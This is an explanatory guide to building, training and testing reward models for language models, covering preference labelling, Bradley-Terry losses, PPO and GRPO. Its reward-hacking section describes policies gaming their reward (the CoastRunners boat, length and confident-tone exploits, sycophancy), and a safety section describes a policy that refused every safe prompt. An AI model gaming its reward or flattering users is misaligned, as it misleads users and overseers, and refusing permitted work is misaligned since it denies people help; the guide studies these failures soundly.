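# Reward models for language and vision-language models: how to build, test and use them

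## What a reward model does in training

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another neural network. Developers of large language models use one during reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a score for each and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The policy may handle only text, or it may be a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Because the policy learns only from the scores at this stage, it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, which can include bad outputs scored highly by mistake.

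The need for a score comes from how language models start out. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and a network with only that training responds to a question by continuing the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. That further training is called post-training, and reward models are one of its tools.

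### Why comparisons stand in for a formula

A program could score answers to a question that has a right answer, such as who is president of the United States. Lambert contrasts that question with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other by GPT-4o. A program could count the lines or test the rhymes, but nobody knows how to turn such counts into a measure of a good poem. Much of what people want from a language model is closer to writing a poem than to naming the president. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests customers sent to an early OpenAI model. Classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle well, made up about 18%.

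Robotics researchers faced the same difficulty earlier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation tends to satisfy the approximation without scrambling the egg as people wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it, and people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape.

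It is easier to recognise good work than to produce or define it. Someone who couldn't write either goldfish poem can still pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips, and found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains and equally useful for learning what people prefer. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. People comparing two items also don't have to keep a scale consistent over hundreds of items, as they would if they were giving marks out of ten.

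The winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer, since the label records only that the other one was worse. People also disagree about which answer is better. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired for their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model learns from many thousands of these comparisons to predict which answer people would choose. It usually does this through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one beats the other.

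### One training step

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, in which they gather prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and basic competence, but it doesn't give the model examples of answers to avoid.

At each step, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset, such as a request to explain tides to a ten-year-old. The policy writes several answers, which differ because it samples each token. The reward model reads the prompt with each answer and returns a score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts. One score usually covers a whole answer. If the explanation of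 tides scored well because of one apt comparison, the score doesn't show which sentence was responsible, and the algorithm has to infer this statistically from many answers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two algorithms that dominate the literature. It trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward that will follow from each point in an answer. PPO makes a token more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. A clipping rule limits each round of updates, so that a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a set margin in the wanted direction.

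Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function and so saves the memory for it. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and measures each against the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines this measure, the advantage, as:

advantage = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

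If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If two of the four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores don't move the policy. GRPO therefore needs a reward model that can separate answers to the same prompt. Score differences between prompts, such as poems scoring higher than tax advice, don't help. Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some drop it, though Lambert points out that the policy may learn most from a prompt with one success among many failures.

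Both algorithms commonly carry a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty makes it costly for the policy to drift from the model it started as. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the main part of the objective is:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

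With natural logarithms, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start receives a penalty of about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers to a prompt from the policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

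### Kinds of reward signal

The score in the training loop can come from ordinary code, a network trained on preferences, or a language model with written instructions. This choice limits what the policy can learn.

A programmatic check is a program that tests an answer. It may compare a maths result with a known solution, run unit tests on software, or measure how far the box that a vision-language model placed around an object overlaps the correct box. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned scorer is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. But a check covers only what somebody has encoded.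 One of Lambert's prompts asks for a short goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and code can verify the first letters but can't judge whether the poem is good. A check on the final result also doesn't cover how the policy reached it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

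To score the poem itself, developers can use a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It can score any text, including for qualities that its labellers recognised but never put into words, such as warmth or tact. However, it combines many people's views on many qualities into a single number and gives no reasons for it. Wang and colleagues describe policies that exploit this by adopting an authoritative tone or heavy formatting, which tended to win approval in the training data. The labels also reward false claims that labellers failed to notice.

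A judge is a language model that receives an answer with grading instructions and writes an assessment, from which the training program reads a score. It can recognise a correct result in an unexpected form, which many simple checking programs cannot. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, compared this kind of model-based verifier with a standard maths-checking program on science and maths tasks over 450 training steps. The model-based verifier did better by 2.0% on average. Developers can also change what a judge looks for by rewriting its instructions, with no new training data. However, a judge has the weaknesses of its underlying language model. Lambert cites studies in which judges graded inconsistently and favoured their own answers over other models'.

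A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met, and a program combines the marks into one score. This leaves the judge much less room for interpretation than an instruction such as "grade this for quality". Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a prompt that asks, on behalf of a museum curator, for five obscure artefacts to fill an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some items are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and others are looser principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail. Rubrics therefore bring some of the clarity of a programmatic check to tasks with no single right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. They also depend on who writes the criteria. The museum rubric mentions accuracy only in passing,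 in an item about clear and well-organised writing, so a judge could plausibly give high marks to an answer listing five artefacts that never existed.

### Reward hacking

All these scores are proxy rewards, which stand in for the quality that developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising that quality. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as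 they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) describes the case as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The points for targets made circling a better strategy than racing, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

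A learned reward model replaces the game's point system with an estimate of human judgement, and the estimate can fail in a similar way. According to Wang and colleagues, higher scores go with better answers early in training. With stronger optimisation, the policy produces kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features such as length or agreement with the user can dominate their scores.

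### From video games to current models

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. Six months later, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues used human feedback at scale. In their system, an agent acted and learned from predicted rewards while people compared clips of its behaviour and a reward model trained on the growing set of comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which was enough for it to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed, with about an hour of human time. Collecting comparisons throughout training, instead of once at the start, also prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

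Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first to continue text in a given style and then to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions in 2022 with InstructGPT, and their three steps became the standard recipe. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO against that model on 31,000 more. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the clearest early evidence that training on a learned reward could improve answers in ways that size alone had not, at least as judged by people similar to those who supplied the labels. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

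Programmatic checks became central later. The Tülu 3 project coined the term RLVR in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025. R1's developers used a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems. Lambert reports that they still finished with a stage that combined programmatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training, so the public record for 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from developers who publish their model weights. These developers use several signals at once. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a complete system. Rule-based programs score logic, code and instruction following, and a model-based verifier scores science and maths. For tasks with no checkable answer, a judge compares each response with a fixed reference response. For research reports, a judge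 marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also combines rubrics with a generative reward model, a judge trained for the purpose, on tasks that are hard to verify. The developers of GLM-5 wrote criteria for chat and role-playing data that include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that laboratories only partly document these practices.

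In several of the newest recipes, developers train separate specialist models for different domains, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Lambert counts nine specialists used to train Kimi K3, and more than ten each for DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

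## Collecting preference comparisons

Each preference pair in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. The reward model's scores reflect the habits and mistakes of the people who labeled the pairs.

### From prompts to labels

Developers need prompts that resemble what users will ask. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Before those versions existed, few people sent GPT-3 instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. The team removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. They also put each user's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the test wouldn't include requests much like those in the training data.

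The answers usually come from versions of the policy, because the reward model will have to score that policy's answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which saves reading time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but many of the pairs share answers, so they give a reward model less information than 36 separate comparisons would. For a vision-language model, the prompt also includes an image.

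OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly for their skill at spotting harmful outputs, and gave them detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. It told them to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people can produce quite different data under different instructions.

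A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the winner was. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two datasets that also record the strength of each preference. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair and either mark their preference as slight or significant or call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each answer from 1 to 5, and the gap between the scores gives the strength of the preference.

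Ratings have a weakness, which is that two people who agree on the better answer may still use the scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger. Training can then use the strength as a margin, m. Ordinary training tries to make the better answer's score exceed the worse one's, while training with a margin tries to increase:

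score of better answer − score of worse answer − m

A strong preference gets a larger m, so the model has to put the two scores further apart. Chittepu and colleagues tested this idea with DPO, and one version predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. But they derived the comparisons of preference strength from language models' scores, so the result doesn't show that people can make such comparisons reliably.

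### What labeller agreement says about accuracy

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers is close to that of other groups. A separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

No reward model could predict labellers' choices with 100% accuracy, because each test label is one person's choice and another person would often have chosen differently. A score well below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is poor. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers left out of it 69.6% of the time.

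The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how labellers' disagreements are spread across pairs. Suppose labellers judge independently and agree 73% of the time, and a perfect model always picks the answer that most people prefer. If every pair is equally hard, each labeller sides with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so the perfect model would score about 84%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would score only about 73%. A measured accuracy of 72% could therefore be close to the maximum or more than ten points below it. Developers can narrow this range by collecting several labels for each test pair, which shows where people split.

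Much of the disagreement between annotators has causes other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In the samples of diverging pairs that the researchers read, differing preferences about the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

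When annotators disagree about a pair, developers can discard it, take a majority vote or keep every label. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which makes the data cleaner but removes evidence that people differ.

### Human labels, AI labels and mixtures

Language models can label pairs far more cheaply than people can. The most detailed comparison of the two is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built a dataset of 40 million pairs at Skywork AI. They relabelled pairs that people had already checked carefully and measured how often each method gave the same label.

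| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The mixtures did best, especially on objective questions, where an AI model with search can check facts that a labeller doesn't know. However, the comparison somewhat favours them because the original labellers had also used search engines and AI models. A high figure therefore partly reflects how closely a method resembles the one that produced the reference labels.

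Liu and colleagues gathered existing pairs from more than 40 public sources rather than writing new answers. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. They curated the pairs in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. AI models described each pair, including its type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. People then labelled a small share under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In each round, the team:

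1. trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones;
2. searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about, taking up to eight for each;
3. had several AI models label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and combined their answers.

The second stage needed no further human work. The team used the best reward model from the first stage to check the remaining pairs, keeping those where it agreed with the existing label and using AI models to settle disagreements. They also filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

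Experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs separated the effects of data quality and quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks. With the full 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A Llama policy trained against this 8-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained against Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

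In a single round, human filtering raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI models alone raised it by 0.1. The gain from human filtering depended on how people worked. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the batches of data in this test started up to 0.6 points apart. They added 1.1 points with the AI-written descriptions and 3.2 with the full protocol and its tools. Most of the value therefore seems to come from checking, and a quick human opinion seems to be worth little more than an AI label.

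Fewer than 20 annotators did this checking over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs back, which raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably the wrong way round, but the team could not afford to verify that pool.

### How labels reward length, confidence and agreement

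Reward models often overvalue length, confident tone and agreement, and these biases can be traced to the labels. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government website that collects votes between chatbots, lists other influences on votes, including how fast an answer appears and whether the voter read both answers carefully.

The effect of length on preferences is hard to study because longer answers often contain more useful material. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of human comparisons, so a preference for it could reflect either its length or its content. People chose the answer designed to be better only 66.9% of the time, which suggests that they weren't simply picking the longer one. The evidence of a problem is clearer in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred clinical answers were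 systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality.

AI labellers, like people, tend to prefer longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question under the same AI judge, controlling for the model that wrote them and their order. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, and of up to 3 places in longer conversations. Replacing people with AI models therefore won't remove the length preference, and developers usually have to correct for it during training.

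*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of whether an answer contained errors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, by 23 features such as assertiveness and truthfulness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped an answer win.

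This finding supported a common explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. According to this explanation, people reward agreement, the reward model learns to reward it too, and training then amplifies it. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far the answer agreed with it.

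In three preference datasets, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which collects choices from people in five countries). In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

The datasets differed most where agreeing with the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever is pleasant to read, while the Community Alignment task is more explicitly about values. Asking people for their preferences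 therefore doesn't inevitably produce a bias towards agreement, and developers can reduce it by changing the question or adding more pairs in which the user is wrong.

### How unclear safety instructions cause over-refusal

Safety labels are particularly sensitive to the instructions annotators receive, because a good answer may be a full reply, a refusal or something in between. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that when instructions at OpenAI left gaps, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. If the instructions don't specify how a refusal should sound, annotators rely on their own taste, and the model may learn to lecture people about their requests.

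The team's most serious problem came from a gap in its sampling instructions, which asked for four varied answers per prompt but didn't specify how often a safe prompt should come with a refusal ranked low. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good (mostly answers to dangerous requests) as refusals marked as bad. The reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers, and the first policy trained on it refused every safe prompt in the test set. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

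These annotators had months of experience with similar work, so inexperience doesn't explain the failure. The team repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal. The next policy no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still answered only 84.7% of safe prompts, compared with 98.1% for a policy trained without safety data. A safety dataset needs examples of bad refusals as well as good ones, and the instructions should specify how many.

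### Whose preferences, and what averaging loses

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. More than 96% of their data was in English, and Skywork's dataset is over 95% English. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences.

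Averaging also loses information within a group. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a majority vote records only that the short answer won. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such votes gave about as large a score gap between two answers when people were split as when they agreed. Training on every label made the gaps smaller overall, but they still didn't distinguish the two cases. The researchers did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which can show that opinion is divided. Even with that model, a policy trained to raise the average score will tend to give everyone the short answer.

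One response is to learn a separate standard for each person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current reward models could support this, using 2,830 pairs in which both answers were generally good but only one met a particular user's known wishes. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than general ones, and one of them scored close to chance. The test was hard for all of them, because the general models saw nothing about the user and the dataset had only one question per person. Having so little data per person is also a practical problem for personalisation, since most users will never label enough pairs to train on.

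There is a good case for judging accuracy and safety by the same standard for all users. Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on who is asking, and a reward model fitted to one person's approval could learn that person's mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect in finished models. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. There is also a technical reason, because Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

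The case for training a reward model for each person is much weaker when preferences differ over length, layout and level of detail, which cause much of the disagreement between annotators. Developers can handle many of these differences by including the user's wishes in the prompt and asking annotators which answer follows them better.

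## Training a model to output a score

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. At every token, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called its hidden state, and its output layer turns that vector into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach a small one, called a head, that gives a single number:

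score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model this way, starting from a supervised fine-tuned version of GPT-3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Developers read the score at the last token because each hidden state in these networks depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an earlier one would miss the rest of the answer.

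### From choices to a loss

Preference data contains choices, so training needs an assumption that connects choices to scores. Suppose a labeller perceives the difference in quality between answers A and B with some random error, and picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

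probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula in this way. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimising:

loss = −log(probability of preferring the answer that the labeller chose)

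If two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model gives the first answer a 0.69 probability of winning. If the labeller chose that answer, the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is −log(0.31), or 1.17. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, while a mislabelled pair continues to produce large corrections in the wrong direction.

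*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences and the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex process. The model simplifies that process by giving the error the same spread for every pair. A score difference of 0.8 therefore always means a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, whether the labellers were unsure which proof was valid or disagreed about how long a poem should be.

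### Why scores from different prompts may not be comparable

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. If the answers above had scored 101.2 and 100.4, the probability would still be 0.69. The amount added to both scores can vary by prompt, so a model could add 100 to every explanation of tides and subtract 5 from every goldfish poem without changing its training loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If labellers compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

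Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. This doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO don't need them to be, because they compare answers to the same prompt. Comparability matters when developers use scores to filter a dataset that covers many prompts.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six released reward models to filter about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The paper then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each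 prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better answers, even for the three models trained on pairs, whose loss didn't require them to learn this.

That information doesn't make the scale dependable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 46 to 60% of those in a second dataset. Training can make scores more comparable across prompts if it includes a target for each prompt's average rating. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this target selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by a model trained only on the differences within prompts. The second model ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer who chose by pairwise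 accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering.

### Base model and number of epochs

Larger base models usually make more accurate reward models, with diminishing gains. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compares ordinary Bradley-Terry models built on several sizes of Qwen3 and trained on the same preference data. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters, 90.3% at both 4 and 8 billion, and 93.5% at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 92.6%, so changing the model family helped more than doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion. A base model's strengths also carry over to the reward model. The *RewardBench 2* benchmark paper (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a family known for mathematics, beat 70-billion-parameter Llama-based ones on maths.

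Larger reward models can also be unstable to train, which is partly why Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy.

Reward models overfit easily, so the usual advice is to train them for only one epoch, a single pass through the preference data. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within one epoch when the team shuffled all the pairs together, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because each answer went through the network only once. More recent evidence weakens the case for stopping at one epoch, as Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best models for two. That count doesn't isolate the effect of the second epoch, but it makes two epochs worth testing on held-out data.

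### Margins for strong preferences

When labellers record how strong each preference is, the margin, m, enters the Bradley-Terry loss like this:

loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of better answer − score of worse answer − m)))

Meta's Llama 2 team introduced this version. In Lambert's example, answers rated 5 and 2 could have a margin of 3. He adds that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing the improvements shrink at larger scale.

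*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) proposes multiplying the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference instead. Suppose a preference has strength 3 and the model already scores the better answer 3 points higher. The margin loss is still 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for two answers with equal scores, while the scaled loss is only 0.15. If the model scores the worse answer 3 points higher, the margin loss is 6.0 and the scaled loss is 9.1. The scaled loss therefore puts more emphasis on serious mistakes and less on pairs the model already ranks correctly. It should also be less affected by labelling errors, because these are more common among slight preferences, which it gives less weight.

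The evidence doesn't settle which version is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* adopted the scaled loss because it had outperformed both alternatives in the earlier HelpSteer work. In DPO experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, however, a policy trained with margins taken from ratings beat plain DPO in 61.3% of comparisons judged by a larger reward model, while one trained with the scaled loss won only 53.7%. The version of their own method that had predicted held-out preferences most accurately lost no accuracy when they replaced the comparisons of preference strength with uninformative labels, so its gain may have come from how it sampled weak preferences.

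Published results for margins conflict. With 40,000 training pairs, adding a margin raised a small model's average score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by about 2 points. With 400,000 pairs, one paper reports a score of 70.2 with a margin and another reports 62.8, though both report 68.2 without one and attribute their figures to the same earlier study.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects to all such adjustments because developers choose the numbers by hand, without modeling how people decide whether to call a preference slight or strong. It recommends ordinal regression, which divides the range of score differences into bands, one for each label, and learns the boundaries from the data. Developers then don't have to decide in advance that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better".

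### Separate heads for separate qualities

A reward model can have more than one head. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two to the same network. The first gives a single score and learns from preference pairs. The second gives a score for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and learns to match ratings of individual answers. The training loss adds the two together:

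loss = Bradley-Terry loss on pairs + squared error on ratings

Unlike the first part, the second part penalises a shift in the scores, because the ratings are absolute. The two datasets can contain different prompts and answers.

Training the two heads together improved both. With 40,000 preference pairs and a 2-billion-parameter base model, the single-score head averaged 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 with ordinary training. The head for separate qualities gained more, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on a 7-billion-parameter base model, probably because detailed ratings are scarce and the preference pairs supplied information the ratings lacked.

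The joint model was also a more reliable reward during reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues ran PPO against the ordinary reward model, that model's score kept rising, but the score from a larger reference grader eventually fell. With the joint model, both scores kept rising. This happened even when training used only the single-score head, so the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learned. Averaging two separately trained models was less effective, and in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the preference model alone. The reference grader was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

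The paper also reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter model's 88.8. The smaller model had 40,000 preference pairs in addition to the ratings that both used. For that comparison, the researchers trained an extra network to weight the qualities. Some weighting is necessary because a plain average would count a high verbosity rating as a merit.

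### Scoring partial answers and reasoning steps

In an ordinary reward model, only the output at the last token is meaningful. Nikulkov tested this by comparing the scores halfway through two answers to see whether they predicted which answer would win. Most ordinary models were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. A single final score is especially limiting for long mathematical solutions, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

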